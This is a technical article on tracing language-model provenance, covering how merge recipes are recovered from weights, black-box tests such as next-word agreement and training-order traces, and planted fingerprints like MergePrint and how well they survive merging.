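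The weights listed in a published recipe can differ from the ones the merge applies, so the recipe needs careful reading before anyone compares it with the result of an analysis. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) prints the mergekit file for a 70-billion-parameter merge. The file names the base, gives a DeepSeek reasoning model a weight of 0.2 and a language-specific fine-tune a weight of 0.6, and sets how much of each task vector DARE keeps. It also turns on normalisation, which makes mergekit divide the weights by their total. A correct analysis would therefore return shares of 0.25 and 0.75.

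### Making the shares add up to one

The obvious method is ordinary least squares, which looks for the shares that make the squared differences between the merge and the mixture as small as possible. It fails on raw weights because models with the same base are almost parallel. A case with three weights shows the problem:

| Model | Weights |
|---|---|
| Base | (10, 10, 10) |
| A | (11, 10, 10) |
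| B | (10, 12, 10) |
| Merge | (10.6, 10.8, 10) |

The cosine between A and B is 0.993. With these exact numbers, ordinary least squares finds the right recipe, 0.6 of A and 0.4 of B. If a little further training moves the merge's third weight from 10 to 10.1, a 1% change, the best fit becomes 0.50 of A, 0.35 of B and 0.16 of the base. This mixture reproduces all three weights perfectly, but it is the wrong recipe.

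Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by requiring the shares to add up to one. If *a* is A's share and *b* is B's, the base's share has to be 1 − a − b, so:

merge = (1 − a − b) × base + a × A + b × B

Subtracting the base from both sides gives:

merge − base = a(A − base) + b(B − base)

The large numbers that all the models had in common are gone, and the quantities in brackets are the task vectors. In the small case:

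(0.6, 0.8, 0) = a(1, 0, 0) + b(0, 2, 0)

So a is 0.6, b is 0.8/2 = 0.4, and the base's share is 0. If the third weight has moved to 10.1, the left side becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0.1). Neither task vector has a component in the third weight, so the 0.1 remains as a residual and the shares do not change.

The investigator can sometimes subtract a parent instead of the base. Subtracting A gives (−0.4, 0.8, 0) = b(−1, 2, 0), so b is again 0.4. If the base has a share of its own in the merge, as it can after task arithmetic, the fit will be wrong unless the base is among the candidates.

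The method also relies on task vectors pointing in clearly different directions, which they usually do. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 176 language-model checkpoints from 16 families. The average cosine between the changes that different fine-tuning runs made to the same base was 0.023, an angle of about 89 degrees.

### Telling a merge from a sibling fine-tune

A close fit is not evidence of a merge. Because the base dominates every model in a family, almost any mixture of its members will have a cosine above 0.99 with the model under test. Bin Adil and Aamir instead measure how much better the mixture fits than the best single candidate, and call this the gain. With residuals measured as sums of squares, it is:

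gain = 1 − (residual of the mixture / residual of the best single candidate)

In the small case, A is the closest single model, with a residual of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8. The mixture leaves no residual, so the gain is 1. With the third weight at 10.1, A's residual is 0.81 and the mixture's is 0.01, so the gain is still 0.99.

A model like C, an ordinary fine-tune that shares a base with the candidates, is the difficult case. Bin Adil and Aamir report a gain of around 0.25 for such siblings, compared with around 0.4 for a merge fine-tuned afterwards and nearly 1 for an exact merge. They set the threshold for calling a model a merge at 0.30. Below it, modelDNA still gives the fitted shares but labels the result "ambiguous" or "single parent".

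Geometry gives the same figure of 0.25. Suppose the task vectors of A, B and C are perpendicular and have length 1. C's squared distance is 2 from A and 1.5 from the midpoint between A and B, so the gain is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25, although neither model contributed to C. The midpoint is closer to C only because it is closer to the base. The base's squared distance from C is 1, and no mixture is closer, so the gain is 0 if the base is also a candidate, which is another reason to include it.

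### Three tests against published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three models whose makers had published how they built them.

The strongest result was for NeuralPipe-7B-slerp. A single fit to the whole model gave shares of 0.644 and 0.356, with a gain of 0.78. These shares are averages, because the real ones differ from layer to layer. Fitting each layer separately recovered the published curve for the attention matrices with a correlation of 0.999 and a largest error of 0.048. For the MLP matrices, whose curve runs the opposite way, the correlation was 0.970. The only visible error in the MLP fit was in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical. Any mixture of them there gives nearly the same weights, so the weights contain little information about the shares.

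The published shares for Monarch-7B's three parents are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, each within 0.011 of the published value, and −0.01 for the base. However, the gain was only 0.219, and modelDNA labelled the result "ambiguous".

DARE's random deletions explain much of the residual. Monarch's recipe keeps 60% of the changes and scales them up to compensate, so a change of +1 becomes either +1.67 or 0. The edited value is right on average but typically off by about 0.8. Over half a million weights, these errors mostly cancel out in the estimated shares but not in the residual, which adds up their squares. Recipes that delete more changes leave more noise. Ritch's DARE merges that dropped 90% of the changes were 0.77 to 0.81 from each parent, compared with about 0.14 for an even average.

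Bin Adil and Aamir tested AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch, first with Monarch and two decoys as candidates. The fit assigned a share of 1.000 to Monarch and roughly 0 to the decoys. The gain was almost zero, and the model was correctly labeled "single parent". When the candidates included AlphaMonarch's grandparents but not Monarch, the fit spread the shares across the older models and gave one of them 0.44. The gain was too low for the merge label, but anyone who read only the shares would have mistaken them for a merge recipe.

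These results are encouraging, but they cover only three models, all descended from Mistral-7B. The tool's developers ran the tests themselves and knew which candidates to enter. Only NeuralPipe received the merge label. The tests include no merge made by plain averaging, task arithmetic or TIES alone, and no model with more than about 7 billion parameters.

### What can go wrong

Recovery suffers most when a candidate is missing. If the company behind the example assistant declares A and the base but leaves out B, fitting the merge in the small case gives 0.6 of A and 0.4 of the base. The gain is only 0.2 because most of the residual remains, even though the recipe looks sensible, since a developer could have added A's task vector at a scale of 0.6. The residual, (0, 0.8, 0), points in the same direction as B's task vector, so comparing it with the task vectors of other fine-tunes could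 reveal the missing parent.

Investigators mostly have to find candidate parents themselves. modelDNA's general scan flags a possible merge only if a model matches two different families, so it misses the usual kind, merges of fine-tunes that share a base. Bin Adil and Aamir plan to have the tool suggest candidates but have not built this. For now, an investigator could compute the cosine between the suspected merge's task vector and that of each public fine-tune of the same base. In the small case, it is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, far above the average of 0.023 that Li and colleagues found for separate fine-tunes. Close relatives of the true parents would also score high, so this method narrows the list of candidates but does not establish which ones are the parents.

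When two parents are nearly identical, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. If their task vectors have a correlation of r, the uncertainty in each parent's share grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). This factor is 3.2 at a correlation of 0.95, above which modelDNA prints a warning, and 6.2 at 0.987, the correlation between two of Monarch's parents. The investigator can then be confident about the pair's combined share, but much less confident about how it is split between them.

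Later fine-tuning adds changes that no mixture of the parents can explain. A parent with a small share is harder to detect after this because less fine-tuning is needed to bring the gain below 0.30. If the parents' task vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a 60/40 merge stays above that threshold until the later changes reach about 86% of the length of one task vector. For a 90/10 merge, the limit is about 22%.

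The method can't analyse frankenmerges and other merges that change the number of layers, and modelDNA rejects them. The investigator would first have to match the layers one by one.

When none of these problems applies, the investigator can get much stronger evidence by rerunning the merge with the fitted shares, as with a declared recipe.

### Why family trees leave merges out

Another line of research tries to map whole populations of models instead of analysing one merge at a time. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, introduced a method called MoTHer, which works in four steps:

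1. Group the models into families according to the distances between their weights.
2. Within each family, treat a short distance between two models as a sign that one is the other's parent.
3. Use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains, to decide which of the two is the parent. Kurtosis tends to rise during general pre-training and fall during specialised fine-tuning.
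4. Find the tree that connects all the models in the family at the lowest total cost, where links that contradict the kurtosis cost extra.

MoTHer correctly placed 83% to 100% of the links in collections of vision models that its developers had trained themselves. It does much worse on models uploaded by the public. In their later atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues tested it on three families from Hugging Face, where it found 33%, 19% and 51% of the parents. In tests by Li and colleagues, it identified the root of only three of 16 language-model families.

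A tree gives every model except the root exactly one parent, so MoTHer has to leave out at least one parent of every merge and may leave out all of them. For example, if A and B have perpendicular task vectors of equal length, a 50/50 merge is equally far from the base, A and B, so MoTHer could attach it to any of the three.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) excludes merging because a model with several parents doesn't fit a tree. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the declared parent with the most downloads, which prevents double counting but doesn't reflect how much each parent contributed. Anyone who used such a dataset to find the descendants of a faulty model would miss every merge in which another parent had more downloads.

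The atlas paper replaces the tree with a graph in which a model can have several parents. On the same three Hugging Face families, this approach found 79%, 80% and 85% of the parents. But for merges, it copies the parents from the model card when the card names them, rather than working them out from the weights. Horwitz and colleagues list recovering multiple parents as an open problem.

The MoTHer paper reports a small experiment on merges, which averaged each pair of three unrelated vision models, fine-tuned each average five times, and correctly identified both parents of all 15 resulting models. The task was easier than the usual one because the weights of unrelated parents are almost perpendicular, so plain cosines are enough to identify them. However, the cosines are a poor guide to how much each parent contributed. One equal average had a cosine of 0.976 with one parent and 0.192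 with the other, apparently because the first parent's weights were about five times as large overall.

Witness Overlap, Li and colleagues' own method, can show which of two related models came first, but it does not recover a merge's parents either. It compares the two models with a third from the same family, called a witness. Two fine-tunes lie in different directions from their base, but the base and one fine-tune lie in roughly the same direction from the other fine-tune. In the small case, the cosine between the directions to the other two models is 0 from the base, 0.45 from A and 0.89 from B, so the base is the likely parent.

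With one witness, this rule picked the right parent in 95.3% of language-model pairs. Li and colleagues also tried it on TIES and slerp merges of two models from one family, where it correctly identified the base as the older model in about 96% to 97% of decisions. An investigator could use the rule to confirm that the assistant descends from the base, but would still need the regression to find A and B.

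### Merges that keep their experts separate

Some merges average the parents' attention matrices but keep each parent's MLP changes as a separate expert, and a trained router sets how much of each expert to use for each input. Because these shares depend on the input, the merge has no fixed recipe to recover, and the investigator has to identify the individual experts instead.

He, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RouteMark*, identify experts by how the router uses them. They run the model on several sets of test images, one for each expert's speciality, and record the router's score for each expert in every layer. After subtracting the average over all experts, they build two fingerprints for each expert. The first is a table of scores by task and layer, which shows how strongly the router favours the expert. The second is a set of percentages showing which tasks the router favours it for.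 They count an expert in the suspect model as reused if it closely matches one expert in the original merge and no others, and as new if it matches several about equally.

They tested this on versions of the image model CLIP, with five experts that had learned to recognise scenes, cars, aerial photographs, satellite images and house numbers. Reused experts had an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.95 to their true counterparts after fine-tuning, after half the weights were pruned, and after other experts were removed, added or replaced. Most scored at least 0.6 higher against their true counterpart than against the next best match. For new experts that had learned to recognise traffic signs or handwritten digits, the gap between the best and second-best matches was at most about 0.10.

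Comparing routing also works after changes that make a direct comparison of weights fail. When He and colleagues reordered the experts' hidden units, the cosine between the experts' task vectors fell to 0.001, while RouteMark's score stayed at 1.000. Their comparison under pruning is less convincing. They report a cosine of 0.000 for whole models after removing the smallest 30% of the weights. If the weights follow a bell curve, this pruning should leave the cosine at about 0.99, so something else probably went wrong.

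RouteMark has a narrower use than its results suggest. It compares two merged models that both have routers, so it can't show that a standalone fine-tune such as A became an expert in somebody else's merge. Its published tests used only image models, with test images chosen to match the experts' specialities, which an investigator may not know. The new experts in these tests had also all learned different tasks from the original five. A router would probably favour any competent house-number expert for pictures of house numbers, so if two companies trained such experts independently, their merged models might still match.

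## Testing a model that can only be queried

Many commercial models run on their supplier's servers, and customers reach them through a website or a programming interface (API). An investigator can't compare the weights of such a model, but can still look for passive fingerprints in its outputs. If the upstream model's developer trained a secret response into that model before release, the investigator can also look for this planted fingerprint.

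### Comparing the next word

A fine-tuned model usually continues a sentence as its parent would. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses this tendency to test a model's parentage. The researchers had five chatbots write thousands of incomplete sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and avoided openings like "To be or not to", which almost any model completes the same way. The investigator gives these prompts to the suspect model and the claimed parent and records only the next token from each. The similarity score is the proportion of prompts on which the tokens match.

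As with weights, the raw score means little without a reference point. Among the smaller pretrained models in the study, the average pair agreed on 33% of prompts, but two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64%. The investigator therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models, which resemble the claimed parent in purpose and ability but are known not to be ancestors of the suspect. A z-test then compares the two proportions. In its standard form, where μ is the agreement with the claimed parent, μ_c the agreement with a control, m the average of the two and T the number of prompts, the formula is:

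z = (μ − μ_c) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

Suppose the suspect agrees with the claimed parent on 62% of prompts and with the closest control on 55%. With 100 prompts, z is 1.0 and the p-value is 0.16, which is not significant. With 1,000 prompts, z is 3.2 and the p-value is 0.0007. The suspect has to agree with the claimed parent significantly more often than with every control, after a correction that keeps the total risk of a chance result at 5%, so the outcome usually depends on the closest control.

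This p-value supports a narrower conclusion than the p-value from the independence test on weights. Its null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the claimed parent no more than with a control. If the p-value is small, the extra agreement is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of prompts, but it could still have a cause other than descent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One had 10 pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 fine-tunes of them. The other had 57 smaller pretrained models and 383 derivatives. The task was to identify each derivative's parent from all the pretrained models in its collection. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the method's matches were correct (precision), and it found the parents of 80% to 90% of the derivatives (recall).

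In the collection of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, smaller differences in similarity become significant, including differences unrelated to descent.

The choice of controls mattered more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, where the models were more varied. Two medical models look very similar if all the controls are general-purpose. Investigators can avoid the worst errors by choosing controls from the same field. They can also use fewer queries by selecting prompts on which known models tend to disagree. Nikolić and colleagues used 500 prompts chosen this way instead of 3,000, with about the same accuracy.

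### When agreement misleads

Even good controls may not prevent a false match when two developers train on the same text. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the next-word test on two models from the open Pythia family. One was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. They were trained separately, so neither descends from the other. Yet they agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tune on only 77.1%. None of the ten controls agreed on more than 64.5%, so the test would have linked the two independent models with a p-value of about 0.00001.

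The prompts in that experiment came from the Pile itself, which probably raised the agreement. Newly written sentences would be a fairer test. A control model trained on the same data would be even better, but for most commercial models only the company knows what that data was.

Nikolić and colleagues did not test merges separately, and their method has particular difficulty with them. When there are several candidate parents, the most similar one must agree with the deployed model more than the other candidates and the controls do. The example assistant should agree closely with both A and B, so neither may stand out clearly, and the test could then identify no parent. If the investigator tests A alone against controls from other families, A will probably pass, but so would the base and C.

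Distillation could produce the same signal as descent, because a student model learns to predict the same next words as its teacher. Nikolić and colleagues did not examine this case, and they classify DistilGPT-2, a distilled version of GPT-2, as a pretrained model rather than a derivative. VAIL's behavioural fingerprints, which compare responses to fixed inputs, have the same ambiguity.

### Traces of the training order

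Kuditipudi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind the independence test on weights, looked for a signal that similar training data cannot imitate. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than older ones. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so the order of the examples is random, and an unrelated model has no way to reflect it. The test works as follows:

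1. Take a random sample of the original developer's training examples and note when the model saw each one.
2. Find the probability that the suspect model gives to each example.
3. Divide this by the probability from a reference model known to be independent, because some text is easier for any model to predict.
4. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the results and the training order.

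If the suspect descends from the developer's model, it should assign slightly higher probabilities to later examples. The correlation converts to a p-value in the same way as the pairing of hidden units, and the p-value is valid whatever the training data contained.

Typical correlations were only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of 0.16 with 10,000 examples, 0.0008 with 100,000, and less than 10⁻²³ with a million.

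In tests on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training records, all but six p-values were 10⁻⁸ or lower. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose makers had hidden the trace only by making the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also found a probable labelling error. One widely used Pythia model is documented as trained on the deduplicated data, but it matched the training order of the full data with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

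The main obstacle is getting the record of the training order. A developer can run the test on its own model if it kept its logs, but an outside investigator needs the developer to disclose at least part of them. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing the order for a harmless subset of the training data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

The number of queries is the other obstacle, and the paper reports it inconsistently. The main text gives 100,000 tokens for the Pythia fine-tunes and 5 million for OLMo. An appendix gives 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for Pythia, which is 6.4 million tokens, and at least a million sequences for OLMo. The larger figures are safer to rely on, because the paper's cost estimate for a commercial API also assumes 64 million tokens. That would have cost only about $179 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, but the plan involves 56 million requests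 for one token each, which a supplier could easily notice and block.

The test can also work when the API returns only text. The investigator gives the model the start of a training example and checks whether the next token it generates matches the one in the example. Sampling one token for each of 3 million prompts gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B.

Some of the tested models were averages of several fine-tunes, but the paper does not report results for merges separately. Every parent in such an average carries a trace of the base model's training order, so the test should detect the example assistant's base about as well as it would in an ordinary fine-tune, but it would not reveal whether A or B contributed. A's developer could test for the order of A's own fine-tuning data, which could distinguish A from other fine-tunes of the same base, such as C, that were not trained on that data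 in the same order. It is unclear whether this would work in practice, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and the merge would dilute the trace. The published experiments on large models all used the order of pretraining data.

A low p-value does not rule out distillation. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the developer's training run, and a student trained on the model's outputs is not independent of that run. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test students, but they found traces of the training order in generated text. They needed 19.2 million tokens from a Pythia checkpoint to reach a median p-value of 0.0003. A student trained on far more of a model's output than that might pick up the trace.

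### Comparing wrong answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead of comparing free text, so every response falls into one of a few categories no matter how the model words it. The paper calls the set of questions for which a model picks a given option a decision region, and tests whether the suspect inherited the claimed parent's regions.

Stemma tests whether the suspect model repeats the claimed parent's mistakes, because any competent model could share the parent's correct answers. It starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public exam-style benchmark, and keeps those where the parent chooses the same wrong option for most orderings of the four answers and an unrelated background model seldom chooses that option. It then ranks the remaining questions, favouring those where the parent strongly prefers its wrong answer, and keeps the top 40.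 The investigator asks the suspect each question with the answers in four different orders, and the score is the proportion of the 160 responses that match the parent's mistake.

Selecting the questions makes it much easier to tell related models from unrelated ones. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its chat version 32 times and the same answer as an unrelated Qwen3 model 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10, and guessing among four options would also produce 10 matches.

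Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models in seven groups, each built around one pretrained model. The AUROC was 0.967. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on at most 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related ones. Stemma remained accurate, with an AUROC of 0.995, in an experiment that changed how the suspect model was deployed, with added documents, different sampling settings and an instruction to answer as Stephen Hawking.

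How a model is deployed can greatly affect the next-word method. Chat services wrap each message in extra formatting and often add hidden instructions. When Zhang and colleagues queried pretrained models with plain text but most suspects through their chat formatting, next-word agreement had an AUROC of only 0.556, close to guessing. With plain text for every model, it reached 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965, although Stemma still detected more related pairs at the 1% limit. They used only the raw agreement rate, without the control models in Nikolić and colleagues' full test. An investigator testing a commercial chatbot should still expect the harder conditions that chat formatting creates.

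Each of the seven groups contained one merge, but the paper gives no separate score for merges. They account for 14 of the 98 related pairs. Stemma missed 12 related pairs at the 1% limit, so it could have missed most of the pairs involving a merge and still scored high overall. A match would also show only that two models belong to the same family, since the benchmark counts any two models in the same group as related.

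The models labelled as distilled each started from their group's own weights and then learned from another model's outputs. One, for example, is a Mistral model trained on text from a DeepSeek model, and the benchmark counts it as related to Mistral. These models test whether inherited weights can still be detected after distillation, but not whether a student with fresh weights would resemble its teacher. Students can pick up their teachers' errors, so shared wrong answers could come from distillation rather than inherited weights.

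| Test | What the investigator needs | Queries to the suspect | Tested on merges? | Could distillation give the same signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word agreement | The claimed parent and suitable controls | 500 to 3,000 | Not separately | Yes, very plausibly |
| Training order | The order of a sample of the training data, and preferably a reference model | Up to tens of millions of tokens or more | Some averaged fine-tunes, no separate result | Possibly |
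| Stemma | Word probabilities from the claimed parent, and a background model | 160, plus some to choose a prompt format | One per group, no separate result | Possibly |

None of these tests would help with V. A text prompt never passes through the example assistant's vision encoder, so the answer contains no information about the encoder's origin. The investigator would need a similar test that uses pictures.

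### Planting a fingerprint before release

A developer can prepare for a future dispute by fine-tuning its model to give unusual responses to secret inputs, called keys. If a suspect model later gives the right response to a key, that is evidence that the developer's weights were reused. The check takes a few queries and doesn't require access to the suspect model's weights or probabilities.

A planted fingerprint is also less likely than a passive trait to spread through distillation. Ordinary prompts don't contain the key, so the response seldom appears in the text that a student learns from. For this reason, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2025), in *MERGEPRINT*, expect that their fingerprints would not transfer to a student, though they did not test this. A match therefore points more specifically to copied weights. However, the developer must plant the fingerprint before release, because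 it can't be added to copies that other people have already downloaded.

Merging is a serious threat to such fingerprints. The fingerprint is part of the marked model's task vector, and a merge shrinks that vector to the model's share. A rough calculation with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), shows why the fingerprint can weaken abruptly. Suppose that, before marking, the log-odds of the secret response are −7, a probability of about 0.1%. Marking adds 12, raising them to 5, or about 99%. If a merge keeps 60% of the change, the log-odds are −7 + 7.2 = 0.2, and the model gives the response 55% of the time. The probability falls to 10% at a 40% share and 1% at a 20% share. Real networks do not respond this regularly, but the example shows how a fingerprint that works reliably in the original model can almost disappear from a merge.

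### Training against a simulated merge

MergePrint deals with the problem by rehearsing the merge. The developer doesn't know which other models a company will add, so the method simulates a merge with the base model alone:

simulated merge = base + α(marked model − base)

Here α is the marked model's share. The simulation leaves out the other parents' task vectors and assumes that they won't interfere much. The method then has two stages:

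1. Choose a common word as the response, such as "transformer", and search for a key that makes the simulated merge likely to produce it but leaves the base unlikely to. The search starts from a random string of 32 tokens and changes one token at a time. In this stage α is 0.3.
2. Keep the key fixed and train the developer's model until the simulated merge gives the response. In this stage α is 0.1, so a tenth of the change to the weights has to be enough.

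In the log-odds example, the search for a key raises the starting point from −7 to a value closer to zero, so less training is needed. The second stage took 18 training steps, and the whole procedure took less than ten minutes. The procedure changed the scores of WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, by an average of 0.15 percentage points on ten benchmarks.

Yamabe and colleagues merged the marked WizardMath-7B with the chat version of Llama 2-7B in nine proportions. With task arithmetic, the merged model produced the secret word every time, even when WizardMath's share was 10%. The fingerprint also did better than two older fingerprinting methods under TIES, DARE and several other merging methods. Seven unmarked models never produced the word.

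The simulation accounts for most of this success. Without it, under task arithmetic, the fingerprint worked 91% of the time when the marked model made up 90% of the merge and never at a 70% share. With α set to 0.3 in the second stage, it worked 20% of the time at a 10% share, 54% at 20% and 97% at 30%. With α at 0.5, the success rate never rose above 24%, even at a 90% share, so Yamabe and colleagues' description of α as the lowest share at which the fingerprint holds is too simple.

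Several fingerprints can survive in the same merge. The researchers planted one word as a fingerprint in WizardMath and another in the Llama chat model, then merged both models with Vicuna. They tried four sets of proportions, some with a marked model making up only 10% of the merge, and each word came up at least 93% of the time.

The method also failed in some tests. Among models with about 3 billion parameters, the success rate at a 10% share under task arithmetic was 60%. When the researchers merged increasing numbers of models in equal shares, the fingerprint disappeared under TIES once they added the seventh, a Japanese model called Swallow-7B. When they planted 20 fingerprints in one model and merged it at a 50% share, two of the fingerprint words never appeared and a third appeared 17% of the time. They calculate that the chance of losing all 20 at a 10% share is about 4 in 10¹⁶,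 assuming the fingerprints are independent. But a merge that weakens one will probably weaken the others, so the real risk is likely to be higher.

### Planting thousands of fingerprints

A developer may be able to use a fingerprint only once, because proving its case requires revealing the key, which other companies can then filter out. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore tried to plant as many fingerprints as possible in one model. They put 24,576 into Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of performance, about a hundred times more than earlier methods allowed.

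The keys are ordinary-looking text, which is harder to filter than a random string. The responses come from a method called Perinucleus sampling, which picks a word that is sensible but uncommon. Take an invented key, "The best way to cook rice is to", and suppose the unmarked model gives these probabilities for the next word:

| Word | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| boil | 0.45 | 0.45 |
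| use | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| rinse | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| start | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| soak | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| steam | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The nucleus consists of the most likely words that together reach a probability of 0.8, here "boil", "use" and "rinse". The developer picks the response at random from the next three words, "start", "soak" and "steam", and trains the model to give it. In the real experiments, the chosen responses had an average probability of 1.4% before training. A word chosen at random from the whole vocabulary would usually be far less likely, and training the model to produce it would distort the weights more. To limit the distortion further, the developer pulls the weights back towards their original values during training and mixes in text that the original model generated.

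A single match proves little, because an unrelated model may also say "soak" now and then. The evidence comes from the total. If the developer tests M fingerprints, chooses each response from k words and claims a match when more than m are correct, the chance of a false claim is at most:

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

The bound holds only if the developer picked the responses at random and kept them secret. With 1,024 fingerprints and three possible words for each, more than 426 correct responses would bring the chance of a false claim below one in a million. The developer could therefore lose more than half the fingerprints to a merge and still have a strong case. If 60% survived, the bound would be about 10⁻⁶³. With only ten fingerprints and the same survival rate, it would be 0.24, which is too high to support a claim.

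Starting from a plausible response should also help a fingerprint survive merging. A probability of 1.4% corresponds to log-odds of −4.2, so training has to raise the log-odds less than it would for a random word, and the response stays more likely if merging keeps only a given share of that change. The pull towards the original weights makes survival harder because it keeps the planted change small.

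### Why studies of Instructional Fingerprinting disagree

Instructional Fingerprinting (IF) is an older method for planting fingerprints. Some researchers have found that these fingerprints survive merging, but Yamabe and colleagues found that they nearly disappeared whenever the marked model made up 50% or less of the merged model. Both results can be right, because "merging" covers very different procedures.

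The method's two main variants are IF-SFT, which trains all the weights, and IF-emb, which trains only the embeddings. Yamabe and colleagues could not get IF-emb to learn the fingerprint properly, so their finding applies only to IF-SFT. In their version, a string of 8 to 15 words from a fixed list prompts the model to reply with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Studies that use another variant, more training or a different response start with a stronger or weaker fingerprint.

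The merge proportions matter most. A fingerprint may be strong in a study that gives the marked model a large share, but almost absent in one that uses even merges. "Share" can also mean different things. In Yamabe and colleagues' two-model merges, the shares always add up to one, so an even merge halves the marked model's task vector. Someone using task arithmetic can instead add both task vectors at full strength, which also treats the two models equally but doesn't shrink the fingerprint.

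The merging method can reverse the result even when the share is the same. At a 90% share, a MergePrint fingerprint planted without the simulated merge worked 91% of the time under task arithmetic and 97% with DARE added, but only 12% under TIES. A fingerprint may consist of the small or outvoted changes that TIES removes. The Swallow result suggests that the other models in the merge matter for the same reason.

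Researchers also count success differently. Yamabe and colleagues report the proportion of sampled responses that begin with the secret word, which was about 6% for IF in an even merge. An investigator who asked only once would probably miss it. If the model samples its answers at random, the chance of at least one hit in 100 tries is 1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰, or 99.8%. Repeating the question doesn't help if the service always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Unmarked models would hardly ever answer a string of unrelated words with the Japanese for hedgehog, so even a few hits would be informative. Confirming how rarely unmarked models give that answer would take many more than 100 queries to them, since no hits in 100 tries only shows that the true rate is probably below 3%.

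The results suggest that IF can survive when the marked model makes up most of the merge, but that a single query is not a reliable way to find it in an even merge or at a lower share. Any claim that a fingerprint is robust to merging needs to include the variant, the models, the merging method and the proportions.

### What a hit means for a merged model

If the example assistant answers A's secret key correctly, and unmarked models don't, then A's weights very probably contributed to it. A correct answer doesn't show how much they contributed, because a MergePrint fingerprint gave the same perfect result at a 10% share as at 90%. A developer could in principle plant several fingerprints that fail at different shares, then roughly estimate A's share from which ones still work. But the merging method and any later training also affect which fingerprints survive, so the estimate would be unreliable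 without knowing how the company built the model.

A hit doesn't show where in the model the contribution is, either. The company could have averaged every layer or copied only some of them, and the response to the key would not distinguish the two. A hit also doesn't show who copied A, because the company might have started from somebody else's merge without knowing that A was in it.

If B's developer had also planted a fingerprint, the assistant might respond to both keys. It could then be a merge of A and B, or it could descend from B alone, if B's developer had started from A and added a second fingerprint. Testing B with A's key would distinguish the two cases, because B would respond to that key only if it had been built from A.

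Averaging A and B should barely weaken a fingerprint in the base model, because both inherit it and their shares add up to one. The exception is if their own fine-tuning had already weakened it. The base is therefore the best place to plant a fingerprint that has to survive merging. But C would also respond to the key, so a hit would show only that the assistant descends from the base.

A miss is weak evidence that the company did not use A. The fingerprint may have faded because A's share was small, because the company used TIES, or because it trained the merge further. The service may also add instructions that change the answer, or the company may have removed the fingerprint deliberately. If an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that the company did or did not use A, and the fingerprint survives half of all such merges, a miss lowers the probability that the company used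 A only from 50% to 33%. If the fingerprint survives one merge in ten, the probability falls only to 47%. A miss is persuasive only when the developer has shown that its fingerprint survives the same kind of merge, with the same share of A, when tested through the same sort of interface.

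## Detecting reuse that someone has tried to hide

A company that wants to hide where its weights came from can delete a model's name in seconds or pay to train a replacement from random weights. The table ranks the main kinds of disguise from cheapest to most expensive.

| Disguise | What the concealer loses | Signals that fail | Signals that usually survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name and metadata | Nothing | Model cards, bills of materials, hashes of any altered file | Every test on weights or outputs |
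| Function-preserving changes | A little computing time, no quality | Hashes, plain cosine similarity, the first version of the independence test | Methods that cancel or undo the change; every test on outputs |
| Further training or pruning | Computing time, and quality if pushed too far | Hashes, sometimes plain cosine and HuRef, weakly planted fingerprints | The independence test, AWM, spectral methods |
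| Retraining parts | More computing time, some accuracy in the new parts | Position-by-position comparison of those parts | The second version of the independence test; all tests on the untouched parts |
| Distillation into fresh weights | The cost of training a whole model, usually some quality | All tests on weights, most planted fingerprints | Possibly tests on outputs |

Renaming a model misleads only people who rely on the record. Function-preserving changes to the weights are much more useful to someone hiding reuse, because they also defeat some weight tests and take almost no effort. When Tang and colleagues reordered the weights throughout Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the plain cosine similarity between each model and its original fell to 0.09 for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama. HuRef's score stayed at 1.0000 because its matrix products cancel the reordering.

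### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, published in August, use a simpler product that also cancels this kind of disguise. Their method relies on the fact that current language models are residual networks, in which each block computes a correction F and adds it to its input:

x_next = x + F(x)

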